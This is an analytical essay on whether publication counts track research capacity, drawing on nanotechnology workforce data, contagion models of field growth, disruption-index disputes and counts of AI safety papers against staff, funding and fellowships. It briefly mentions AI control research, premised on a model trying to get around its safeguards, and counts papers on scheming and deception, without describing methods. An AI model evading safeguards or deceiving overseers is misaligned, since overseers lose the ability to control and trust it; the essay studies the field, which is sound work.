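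Counting only papers from a fixed set of journals or conferences prevents a database's expansion from affecting the trend. Peer review also keeps out some of the papers that flood preprint servers. But the venues can grow, as ACL has, so an analyst should still use a topic's share of the papers at each venue. AI may be affecting submissions too. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that ICLR's yearly growth in submissions rose from 25% before ChatGPT to 59% afterwards. A fixed list also becomes less representative as researchers move to new venues, so it works best over a few years.

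Counting full-time-equivalent authors is the best protection against rising output per person. Each author counts as the fraction of their papers that are on the topic. Someone with two relevant papers out of four counts as half an author, and still counts as half if they use AI to double their output to four out of eight. The method requires a reliable way to distinguish authors with the same name, and it counts a newcomer whose only paper is on the topic as a full author, no matter how long they spent on it.

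## Do paper counts track the number of researchers?

Counting authors instead of papers corrects for rising output per person, but even a perfect author count would measure only part of a field's research capacity. That capacity also includes skills, money, computing power, and access to data, instruments or models that belong to someone else. American nanotechnology, for example, relied partly on a network of shared laboratories that had about 4,500 users in 2007, according to Roco's *The Changing Face of Nanotechnology* (2008).

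Capacity is an input, papers are an output, and progress is what the papers add to knowledge. A laboratory that buys a faster computer gains capacity and may use it to solve harder problems without publishing more papers. Researchers who split a study into several papers raise output without adding capacity or progress.

### Researchers times papers per researcher

The number of papers a field publishes in a year is the number of researchers multiplied by the average number of papers per researcher, so the growth factors multiply too. If papers grow 12% a year, the number of researchers might be growing 12% a year with constant output per researcher, or 2% a year with each researcher publishing 9.8% more annually (1.02 × 1.098 ≈ 1.12). After ten years, the number of researchers would have roughly tripled in the first case and grown by 22% in the second, with identical paper counts.

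Publication counts therefore grow at the same rate as the number of researchers only while papers per researcher stay constant. An analyst could correct for a steady rise in that ratio, but the ratio that Tijssen and colleagues measured did not rise steadily, and AI-assisted writing may now be pushing it up.

Team size also affects the ratio of papers to researchers. If each researcher is named on four papers a year and the average paper has four authors, the field publishes one paper per researcher each year. If the average rises to five authors and nothing else changes, the field publishes 0.8 papers per researcher, so the paper count falls by a fifth while the number of researchers stays the same.

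The ratio of papers to authors also differs between fields. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, list 5,135 papers and 3,410 authors, or 1.5 papers per author, for cosmological inflation, a theory about the very early universe. For prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, they list 11,074 papers and 14,620 authors, or 0.76 papers per author. Applying the inflation ratio to the prion papers would give an estimate of about 7,400 authors, about half the actual number.

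### Recruitment as contagion

In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) modelled the number of authors directly. They adapted an epidemic model that divides N people into four groups: S could take up the field, E are learning it, I publish in it and can teach it, and R have stopped.

Potential recruits (S) start learning at a rate of β·S·I/N, which depends on how often they meet active authors (I) in a population of N. Learners (E) begin to publish at a rate of κ·E, so the average apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years, but further contact with authors can shorten it by adding ρ·E·I/N to that rate. Authors stop publishing on the topic at a rate of γ·I. The pool of potential recruits also grows, usually by Λ·N a year.

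The researchers fitted the model to six fields. Contact with an author recruited people far more effectively in inflation theory (β = 13.4) than in carbon nanotubes (β = 0.99). The researchers suggest that a pencil-and-paper technique is easier to take up than one that requires a laboratory. Money and equipment also limit how quickly people can join a field.

The close fits are weak evidence for the model because it has nine adjustable parameters, counting the starting size of each group, and the researchers fitted it to cumulative author totals, which are smooth and can only rise. *The power of a good idea*, a set of slides by Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues on the same work, quotes John von Neumann's remark that he could fit an elephant with four parameters. The paper's recruitment rates for carbon nanotubes and quantum computing are also inconsistent. They are 40 to 50% a year in the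 text, but 4% and 103% in the table.

The model predicted that growth in quantum computing would begin to level off within five to ten years. Quantum machine learning boomed after 2015, which suggests that any slowdown was brief.

### The scaling law

Bettencourt and colleagues also found a simple relationship between papers and authors in all six fields:

new papers in a year = C × (new authors in that year)^α

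C is a constant, and the exponent α determines whether papers grow faster or slower than the number of people entering the field. Doubling the number of new authors multiplies papers by 2^1.32, or about 2.5, when α is 1.32, and by about 1.7 when α is 0.78. The last column gives the reverse calculation, from papers to people.

| Field | Exponent | Papers if new authors double | New authors if papers double |
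|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing (after about 1995) | 1.37 | ×2.6 | ×1.7 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | ×2.5 | ×1.7 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | ×2.4 | ×1.7 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | ×2.2 | ×1.8 |
| H5N1 influenza (bird flu) | 0.87 | ×1.8 | ×2.2 |
| Prions | 0.78 | ×1.7 | ×2.4 |

These differences become larger as fields grow. If papers rose tenfold, the number of new authors per year would have risen about sixfold in carbon nanotubes and about nineteenfold in prions. An analyst who knows a field's exponent could correct for this, but the exponent can change. In quantum computing, it was 1.00 until the mid-1990s, then rose to 1.37 after new algorithms and experiments showed what such computers might do.

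Bettencourt and colleagues interpret an exponent above 1 as rising productivity and one below 1 as a typical sign of a dying subject. Neither interpretation seems reliable. H5N1 research has an exponent of 0.87, yet the number of authors was rising fast with no sign of slowing. Biomedical papers tend to have many authors, so growing teams could produce a low exponent in a healthy field.

The exponent can also be high when productivity is constant, because the law relates papers to new authors only, while established authors keep publishing. Suppose a field gains 100, 150 and 200 authors in its first three years, nobody leaves, and everyone writes one paper a year. The field then publishes 100, 250 and 450 papers in those years. Between the first year and the third, the number of new authors doubles and the number of papers rises 4.5-fold, which implies an exponent of about 2.2.

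The law must also fail in a field that stops recruiting. It would predict no papers at all, however many established researchers remained.

The author counts are also uncertain. Of the six fields in the 2008 paper, carbon nanotubes had the most authors, and H5N1 still had few. Bettencourt and Kaiser later listed only 4,190 authors for carbon nanotubes and 66,629 for H5N1. Either the searches changed substantially or the later table swaps the two rows.

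### Nanotechnology's tenfold workforce

The number of people working in nanotechnology seems to have grown much faster than the number of papers. The first four rows below come from Roco's 2012 presentation, and the last two follow from them.

| Worldwide | 2000 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 18,085 | 78,842 | ×4.4 |
| Workforce | about 60,000 | about 600,000 | ×10 |
| Product sales | about $30 billion | about $300 billion | ×10 |
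| Public and private research spending | about $1.2 billion | about $18 billion | ×15 |
| Papers per 100 workers | 30 | 13 | −56% |
| Papers per $1 million of research spending | 15 | 4.4 | −71% |

Roco's workforce figures are probably not a count of people. Sales per worker are exactly $500,000 in both years and in his forecasts for 2015 and 2020, so he seems to have derived the number of workers from the size of the market. If the figures are nevertheless accurate, an analyst who used papers to track the workforce would have missed more than half of its growth.

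Roco (2003), in *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology*, explicitly derives the workforce forecast from market size, writing that a $1 trillion market in 2015 would require about 2 million workers. If he estimated the 2000 and 2010 workforces in the same way, the fall in papers per worker shows only that estimated sales grew faster than papers. The sales figures are also doubtful. A National Academies committee could not verify the basis of market estimates by the consultancy Lux Research.

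Other estimates of the workforce differ widely. Roco's 2008 slides list 10,000 workers and a $40 billion market, while his later table lists 60,000 workers and a $30 billion market. NIST, the US standards agency, described a nanotechnology community of about 50,000 around 2005. If that figure is for the United States, as the context suggests, it is about a third below the 74,000 that Roco's US figures for 2000 and 2010 would imply for 2005, assuming steady growth.

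The same committee cites Lux's estimate that companies worldwide created about 9,250 nanotechnology jobs in 2004, most of them for highly qualified researchers. If Roco's world total grew steadily, it rose by about 31,000 workers that year. Universities and government laboratories, which Lux's estimate excludes, would then have had to add about 22,000 of them.

The whole fall in papers per worker could be an artefact of Roco's estimate of 600,000 workers in 2010. If the workforce was really about 262,000, papers per worker did not fall. Roco's estimate would then be 2.3 times too high, and the figures above disagree by much more than that.

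Some of it may still be real, because many nanotechnology workers make products and never write papers. Bettencourt and Kaiser found 333,990 people who published on nanotechnology from 1990 to 2010. Their search seems about as broad as Roco's, since they found 521,075 papers for those years and his counts would add up to roughly 460,000 for 2000 to 2010. If Roco's 600,000 is right, at least 44% of the workers in 2010 had never published in the field. As an industry grows out of a science, the proportion of workers who publish should fall, and paper counts will understate workforce growth even if each scientist publishes as much as before.

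The same shift would help explain why papers grew so much more slowly than funding. Companies have less reason to publish, and in 2006 they spent about $6 billion on nanotechnology research, compared with about $4.6 billion from national governments. In the United States, papers seem to have followed the number of funded projects more closely than the total budget. From 2001 to 2007, the number of active National Science Foundation awards rose 2.3-fold, while the national initiative's budget rose 3.1-fold. American papers would have roughly doubled over that period at their average growth rate for the decade.

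### More papers and slower ideas

Paper counts are a better guide to the number of researchers than to progress. In studies by Milojević and by Kang and colleagues, measures of knowledge grew more slowly than the number of papers, and some researchers think the growth in papers itself slows the spread of new ideas.

In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. A tenfold rise in the number of papers published per year stabilised the ranking about as much as 15 years of ageing did. Their explanation is that people who cannot read everything fall back on famous papers their colleagues already know.

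Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021) reports that when electrical engineering had 10,000 new papers a year, the top 1% of papers received almost 9% of citations and the bottom half received 44%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received almost 17% and the bottom half about 20%.

Older scientists changed their habits too. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a top 1% paper, so the pattern is less likely to come only from new generations with different training. But Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot directly rule out that a field first settles on a fruitful set of ideas and then grows because of them, which would make a stable list of classics a sign of success.

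Two later papers offer mixed evidence. *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (2023) reports that in larger fields of physics, the more disruptive papers tend to receive fewer citations than average. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) finds that new papers now receive more citations in their first two years than they used to, and that fewer go uncited, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody notices them. In its model, however, very rapid growth can lead to stagnation.

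*Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, a reply from an immunologist with more than fifty years in the field, agrees with Chu and Evans. It describes a research culture overloaded with information, but this is one person's experience.

### The dispute over disruption

Other researchers have tried to measure new ideas by whether a paper displaces the work it builds on. The usual score is the CD index, (F − B)/(F + B + R). F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that every later paper counted cites the paper and none of its references.

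In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk reported that the average score had fallen for decades. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the fall to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero, so a single later citation gives it a perfect score. A plotting error had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from the original charts. Removing them from the data almost eliminated the decline in the average score for papers.

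Holst and colleagues then checked a random sample of 100 papers that had perfect scores and no recorded references, and found that 93 did have references in the original document. As databases improved, such errors became rarer and the average score fell.

Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that a decline remains after controlling for these records. In their regression, the remaining decline is about 0.013 between 1945 and 1969, on a scale from −1 to 1. They consider the full decline large because it matches the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

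*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. The number is less persuasive than it looks, because many of the studies use the same index and similar databases, and the list's five authors include the three people who made the original claim. Studies that don't rely on citations are better evidence, including one that found a decline by analyzing the text of American patents. There are exceptions, such as a rise in disruptive AI research after 2014.

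One study on the list found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. This matters more for forecasting than the average score does, because at 5% growth a year the literature would have grown almost fifteenfold in that time. Missing references could have distorted this result too, but if it is even roughly right, forecasts of breakthroughs based on the growth in papers would have been badly wrong.

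Economic measures differ from paper counts even more. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity, meaning economic growth relative to research effort, has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year. Papers per researcher rose over the last two decades of that period. But economic growth depends on much besides research, and *Below the Surface* also points to recent fundamental advances in biology, astronomy, mathematics and AI.

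### From hiring and funding to papers

In the contagion model, the average time between starting to learn a field and publishing in it was 1.4 years for H5N1, 2 for carbon nanotubes, 2.4 for quantum computing, 4 for cosmic strings, 4.5 for prions and 5 for inflation. Bettencourt and colleagues inferred these times from each field's growth, not from individual careers, but the times are plausible for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

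The model assumes that a learner is equally likely to start publishing at any moment, so the proportion who have started after t years is 1 − e^(−κt). If 1,000 people entered inflation research together, about 180 would publish within one year and 630 within five. In H5N1 research, the figures would be about 510 and 970.

Papers lag behind hiring, so the paper count of a growing field reflects an earlier, smaller workforce. If the number of researchers grows 40% a year and papers lag by three years, the field now has 2.7 times as many researchers as the paper count reflects. At 5% growth, it has only 16% more. Paper counts still give the correct growth rate while the workforce grows at a steady rate, but they would not show a hiring freeze for about three years.

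Funding can raise paper counts sooner if it attracts people who already have the skills. Roco estimated that government spending on nanotechnology worldwide rose from $825 million in 2000 to $1.49 billion in 2001 and $2.35 billion in 2002. Spending grew fastest in 2001, by 81%. Schmoch and Thielmann found that nanotechnology papers grew fastest between 2001 and 2002, by 22%.

A gap of about a year is too short for most newly trained researchers to have published. Some of the jump in spending may come from governments that had just begun to report a nanotechnology budget, and some of the new papers may come from scientists who relabeled existing work. Other scientists could move into the field with little retraining. The best fit for carbon nanotubes starts with about 500 people who were almost ready to publish, and Bettencourt and colleagues explain that many of them already worked on similar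 forms of carbon.

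## Counts of AI safety papers as a measure of the field's capacity

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some train systems to do what people intend (alignment), some study how models arrive at their answers (interpretability), and others attack models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming) or test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Funders and governments want to know whether the field's capacity is growing fast enough. Nobody keeps a census of the field, so they may be tempted to rely on the growth in papers instead.

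Researchers don't agree on which papers count as AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential agenda from 2016, included making systems robust in unfamiliar conditions, which some researchers now regard as ordinary engineering. Researchers also disagree about whether discrimination and other present-day harms belong to AI safety or to a separate field called AI ethics. The measured growth rate depends heavily on whether a count includes each of these topics.

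### Forty-five thousand articles or two hundred

The broadest count comes from ETO, the CSET project that forecasts growth in research communities. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. Yearly output grew 312% over that period, or 33% a year.

ETO counts any research meant to make AI systems work as intended, with few harmful side effects, when people use them. This includes work on robustness, bias and explainability, but excludes most work on privacy and purely philosophical arguments about fairness.

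In 2026, researchers made a much narrower count by having a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. They counted papers on the alignment, misuse and inner workings of advanced AI, and put papers on reliability, explainability and fairness in other classes.

| Conference year | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects | Safety's share |
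|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The three conferences accepted 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, so ETO's total of 45,000 is about 200 times as large. Most of that gap comes from ETO's broader coverage. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, ETO's database holds about 2.25 million AI articles, roughly 100 times as many as the conferences accepted. The remaining factor of two arises because safety papers made up about 1% of the conferences' papers, compared with 2% of ETO's articles.

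The gap in growth rates is harder to explain. Safety papers at the conferences grew 83% a year from 2019 to 2023, against ETO's 33%. The conference figure is exaggerated because it starts from only nine papers, but growth from 2020 was still 57% a year.

The definition probably explains much of the difference. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, applied a similarly narrow definition to 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or 38-fold, while ethics papers rose only from 318 to 1,213. Counting both as safety research lowers the annual growth rate from 107% to 48%.

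Silva chose the narrow definition because AI companies use it in their safety policies, but objects that it leaves out some harms. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The dispute over whether such harms belong in the count is partly about values, so better data will not settle it.

Two counts can also be similar in size but contain different papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found 2,874 papers on safety alone at twelve conferences, using keywords and then a language model. Silva matched 1,882 of these papers to the ten-conference data. Only 27% of the matched papers fell in the narrower safety class, while 31% counted as reliability research and 32% as general machine learning.

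ETO's method may also have exaggerated the field's growth. Its staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then used simple rules to label many more as training data for a classifier. Most of the rules were based on keywords, but ETO says it also considered other clues, such as the year of publication. A rule that treats recent articles as more likely to be about safety would make the field appear to grow faster.

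### What changed in 2024

ETO's data end just before the largest jump. From 2023 to 2024, the number of safety papers at the three machine learning conferences rose 3.7-fold, and Silva's count rose 3.6-fold, from 160 to 580. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both projects sorted papers into nearly the same classes and subfields, used DeepSeek models, and drew on many of the same conferences.

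A more independent source supports the general picture. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) grouped papers from 2020 to 2025 into topics by content and found the steepest growth in safety and robustness.

The conferences' expansion explains little of the jump in safety papers. They accepted 35% more papers in 2024 than in 2023, while the share about safety rose 2.7-fold. An influx of dedicated safety researchers can't explain the jump either, because the number of technical staff at safety organisations was growing by only about a quarter each year.

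The arrival of capable language models fits the timing much better. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the ICLR 2023 submission deadline and two months before the ICML 2023 deadline. The 2024 conferences were the first for which all authors had most of a year to respond.

The topics of safety papers also changed between 2020 and 2025. In Silva's data, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of papers to 33%, while work on attacking, restraining and testing models rose from 18% (about 6 papers) to 60% (about 770).

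Some of that increase comes from how the definition treats language models. Silva counts attacks on a narrow image-recognition model as reliability research, but attacks on a language model as safety research. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2021 and chatbots in 2024 would therefore enter the count without changing specialty. The field still gains, because this person now studies the systems that worry safety researchers, but a forecaster would be wrong to count the new papers as new specialists.

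If reliability papers were added to safety papers in every year and the combined share rose far less steeply than the safety share, researchers switching to language models would explain much of the jump. Silva recommends the same combination to readers who prefer a broader definition.

The field's older theoretical work barely grew. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, went from about six of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025, while its share of the total fell from 18% to 0.6%. The most likely explanation for the 2024 figures is that existing machine learning researchers turned to language models, and some of the problems they found there count as safety.

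### A forecast from 2023

In the three-conference series, safety papers rose from 31 in 2021 to 101 in 2023. A forecast made at the start of 2024 that assumed the same growth rate would have predicted 329 papers for 2025, but the actual number was 744.

| Method | Forecast for 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change from 2023 | 101 | −86% |
| Growth from 2021 to 2023 continues | 329 | −56% |
| Growth from 2022 to 2023 continues | 447 | −40% |
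| Growth in share from 2021 to 2023 continues, with the true number of accepted papers | 430 | −42% |

Extending the trend gave better forecasts than assuming no change, unlike in nanotechnology after 2015, but every version of the forecast was far too low. Even an analyst who knew how large the conferences would become would have missed most of the rise (last row), because safety's share reached 6.1% instead of the 3.5% its trend implied.

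An analyst who then extrapolated the faster trend would have made the opposite error and overestimated growth. The share quadrupled from 2023 to 2025, doubling each year on average, and another doubling would have brought it to 12% in 2026. The share at ICLR and ICML that year was 8.3%. NeurIPS comes later in the year and may raise the full-year figure a little, but its share would have to be extraordinarily high for that figure to reach 12%.

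This backtest was also easier than a real forecast because the researchers wrote their definition in 2026, when they knew which subjects had become important. An analyst in early 2024 might have counted a different set of papers. The search used for the Metaculus question on AI safety did find a different set, mostly work on explainability.

### Staff, money and training places

If paper counts were a good measure of capacity, they would have grown about as fast as the field's staff and funding. A 2022 estimate put technical AI safety staff at about 300 full-time equivalents, with another 100 in governance and other non-technical work. A 2025 update gave figures of about 600 and 500. The table compares this growth with growth in papers and funding.

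| Measure | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at three conferences | 48 (2022) | 744 (2025) | 149% |
| Technical safety staff | about 300 (2022) | about 600 (2025) | 26% |
| Non-technical safety staff | about 100 (2022) | about 500 (2025) | 71% |
| Largest funder's commitments | $168 million (2024) | $351 million (2025) | 109% |
| Largest funder's commitments | $351 million (2025) | over $1 billion (2026, expected) | at least 185% |

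The number of papers rose more than 15-fold while the number of technical staff doubled, so papers per technical staff member rose from 0.16 to 1.24. An analyst who assumed a constant ratio would have inferred about 4,650 technical staff in 2025, nearly eight times the estimated number.

The headcounts are rough. The 2025 estimate relies largely on organisations' websites and staff profiles, and it omits many university researchers and Chinese groups. It also assumes that each organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded, so Google DeepMind is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. This assumption overstates the early field's size and understates its growth. A curve fitted to these data shows technical staff growing by 21% a year, which is probably too low.

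Headcounts depend on definitions as much as paper counts do. The 2025 list gives 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports a rough estimate from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, of about 373 people at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of their workforce. The estimate includes about 200 people at OpenAI, compared with 15 in the 2025 list. Hiring can hardly explain such a difference within months. Olson probably counted many people whose work protects users of current products.

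Still, staff numbers could have kept pace with papers only if the error were enormous and had grown since 2022. The headcount trend was also easier to forecast. A 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, and the updated list had 620, so the forecast was 22% too low after three years. Part of that gap came from adding organisations that the first list had missed. The papers forecast was 56% too low after two years. Organisations keep most of their staff from year to year, whereas each year's papers are all new.

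Funding has grown at a rate closer to that of papers. Commitments from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, as did the number of conference papers. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the commitments in the table, which cover technical safety, security and building up the field.

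That match looks like a coincidence. Only 120 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, about 5%, list Open Philanthropy as a funder, although it appears twelve times as often as any other philanthropic funder. Committed money also takes time to become research. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and its $68 million for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, is spread over three years.

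Other donors are expanding as well. The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million from 13 funders in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and they leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. But it seems clear that funding is roughly tripling. An analyst who looked only at paper counts in 2026 would have seen growth slowing in the year when philanthropic funding grew fastest.

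Training places are another early sign. Technical research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes in 2026, several times the number of technical staff counted a year earlier. Some people attend more than one fellowship, and not all participants will stay in the field. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its earlier participants went on to work on AI safety, but it is unusually selective.

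Organisations may not be able to absorb so many newcomers. They report a shortage of senior researchers to supervise them and of experienced managers to help an organisation grow. A publication count would not show either shortage, and could even rise if junior researchers wrote many small papers.

### Who writes the papers

The number of safety papers grew faster than the number of safety staff mainly because most of the new authors work outside safety organisations and teams. In 2019, organisations or funders that were dedicated to safety or had safety teams produced or funded 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three conferences. In 2026, they produced or funded 150 (16%) of the 954 papers whose full text the researchers could obtain.

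Papers from these organisations and funders grew 30-fold over seven years, while all other safety papers grew 200-fold, from 4 to 804. The researchers may have missed some connections because they searched only for names on a fixed list and read only part of each paper's acknowledgements. However, they would have had to miss hundreds in 2026 to change this result.

Most authors do not stay long enough to count as specialists. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people who had written only safety papers in their data, and 1,233 of them (13%) had two or more. That understates the number of regular safety authors, because Roytburg and Miller put anyone whose papers also used AI ethics terms in a mixed group, and people with many papers are more likely to have used those terms. Even so, counting every author as a safety researcher would clearly overstate the workforce.

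Outside authors still add capacity. If an average conference paper takes one person-year of work, spread over its authors, the 804 outside papers in 2026 represent the work of about 800 full-time researchers, more than all the technical staff in the 2025 list. One person-year is a guess, and half a person-year would give about 400 researchers. Either way, a headcount limited to safety organisations misses a large part of the research.

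Companies, by contrast, have many staff but few papers. From 2019 to 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers appeared on 107 safety papers at the three conferences, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. OpenAI's total averages about nine a year, though the company may have had 200 safety staff by 2026. Much of the companies' research is never presented at a conference.

### Which uses the counts can support

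Conference papers are good evidence that interest in AI safety has risen. AI safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%, an increase too large for classification errors to explain. Acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%, so the conferences did not simply start accepting a larger share of submissions. The count is adequate for a government that wants to know whether machine learning researchers take the subject seriously.

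Paper counts are much less suitable for comparing subfields. In the 2025 staff list, organisations that mainly do interpretability have 122 people, and three that mainly test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute) have 100. Yet the three conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability and 55 on evaluating dangerous capabilities, or 89 including those on scheming and deception, which these groups also study.

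Interpretability had at least seven times the capacity of this kind of testing by paper count, but about the same capacity by the staff list. The true ratio is probably somewhere in between, because the list classifies whole organisations and leaves out most academics, many of whom work on interpretability. Testers often publish their results as reports, sometimes for one company or government, and have little reason to wait for a conference.

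AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to get around them, is a more extreme case. The three conferences accepted nine papers on it in eight years, and Silva's ten conferences accepted only two in six years. Coefficient Giving nonetheless recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which pioneered the subject, whereas anyone who allocated money by paper counts would have thought there was almost nothing to fund.

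Counts for small subfields also depend on how the classifier separates one subfield from another. The three-conference count includes 298 papers on adversarial robustness, while Silva found 127 across more conferences. The three-conference count covers an additional half-year of rapid growth, but the two classifiers probably also divided papers differently between adversarial robustness and red-teaming, where Silva found 422 papers and the three-conference count includes 286.

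Comparisons between countries can change from one edition of the data to the next. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found that 40% of articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors. In the next edition, which covered 2018 to 2023, the figure was 30%.

The two periods share five years, so if the American share of the earlier articles had stayed at 40%, only about 15% of the articles from 2023 could have had American authors. A change in the data is far more likely than such a sharp drop, particularly as many records lack the authors' affiliations. China's share was 12% in both editions, but ETO counts only articles with English titles and abstracts, which leaves out an unknown amount of Chinese work. These figures can support the claim that the United States publishes more than any other country, but not that its lead is shrinking.

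Paper counts can't give even a rough estimate of the number of researchers unless someone has recently measured the ratio of papers to researchers. That ratio rose almost eightfold in three years, and AI-assisted writing may now be raising it further. Counting people who have written at least two safety papers in the past three years would be better, although it would still miss researchers who don't publish at conferences.

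Forecasting five years ahead is the least defensible use of these counts. If the number of safety papers kept growing at its rate from 2023 to 2025, there would be about 110,000 in 2030, nine times as many as the three conferences accepted on all subjects in 2025. If it grew only as fast as the number of technical staff did, there would be about 2,400. The past counts are not a good basis for choosing a particular number in between.

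Forecasts from earlier data were no better. At the start of 2022, extrapolating from growth since 2019 would have given a forecast of 368 papers in 2025, while extrapolating from the latest year's growth would have given 63. The actual number was twice the higher forecast.

### Repairing the measure, and spoiling it

The case for counting papers is mostly practical. Titles and abstracts are public, and a language model can read tens of thousands of them cheaply. Silva cut the cost by about 81% by screening every paper with a short prompt and using a detailed one only for likely candidates. Two different models agreed on 98% of the screening decisions.

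Anyone can also rerun a count of papers with a different definition of AI safety. Headcounts are harder to repeat because they depend on one person's judgement of who works on safety and for how much of their time.

However, two models that agree on a label can both be wrong. When the two models disagreed about whether to keep a paper, a human reviewer agreed with Silva's main model in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, the main model had kept papers it should have dropped. Silva's second stage removed nearly a third of the safety papers that had passed the first. This corrects many such errors but relies on a difficult judgement about how central safety is to each paper.

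A yearly staff survey would fix the largest weakness. It should cover universities and AI companies, record the share of each person's time that goes to safety, and count senior researchers separately. Organisations added later should also supply their past staff numbers, so that better coverage does not look like growth.

Paper counts would be better compared with money spent than with money promised, since grants can cover several years. Spending on computing power should be reported separately, because Coefficient Giving now encourages organisations to ask for larger computing budgets, which can expand research without adding staff. Counting reports from a fixed list of organisations alongside conference papers would make work on control and model testing more visible. Publishing both a narrow and a broad paper count would show how much of any rise depends on the definition of AI safety.

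None of this would protect the count from a funder who paid for papers. The classifiers read only titles and abstracts, so authors could get a paper counted by rewriting a few sentences. In 2025 the three conferences accepted about 11,500 papers that did not count as safety research. If 5% of them had been reworded well enough to pass as safety research, the count would have risen by 77% without any new experiments.

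Paying for papers would also divert effort from other work. An organisation that tests models for a government could publish more by studying easier questions that suit a conference, and a senior researcher could write another paper instead of training newcomers. Both choices would increase the number of papers but reduce the field's capacity, which the funder wanted to build.
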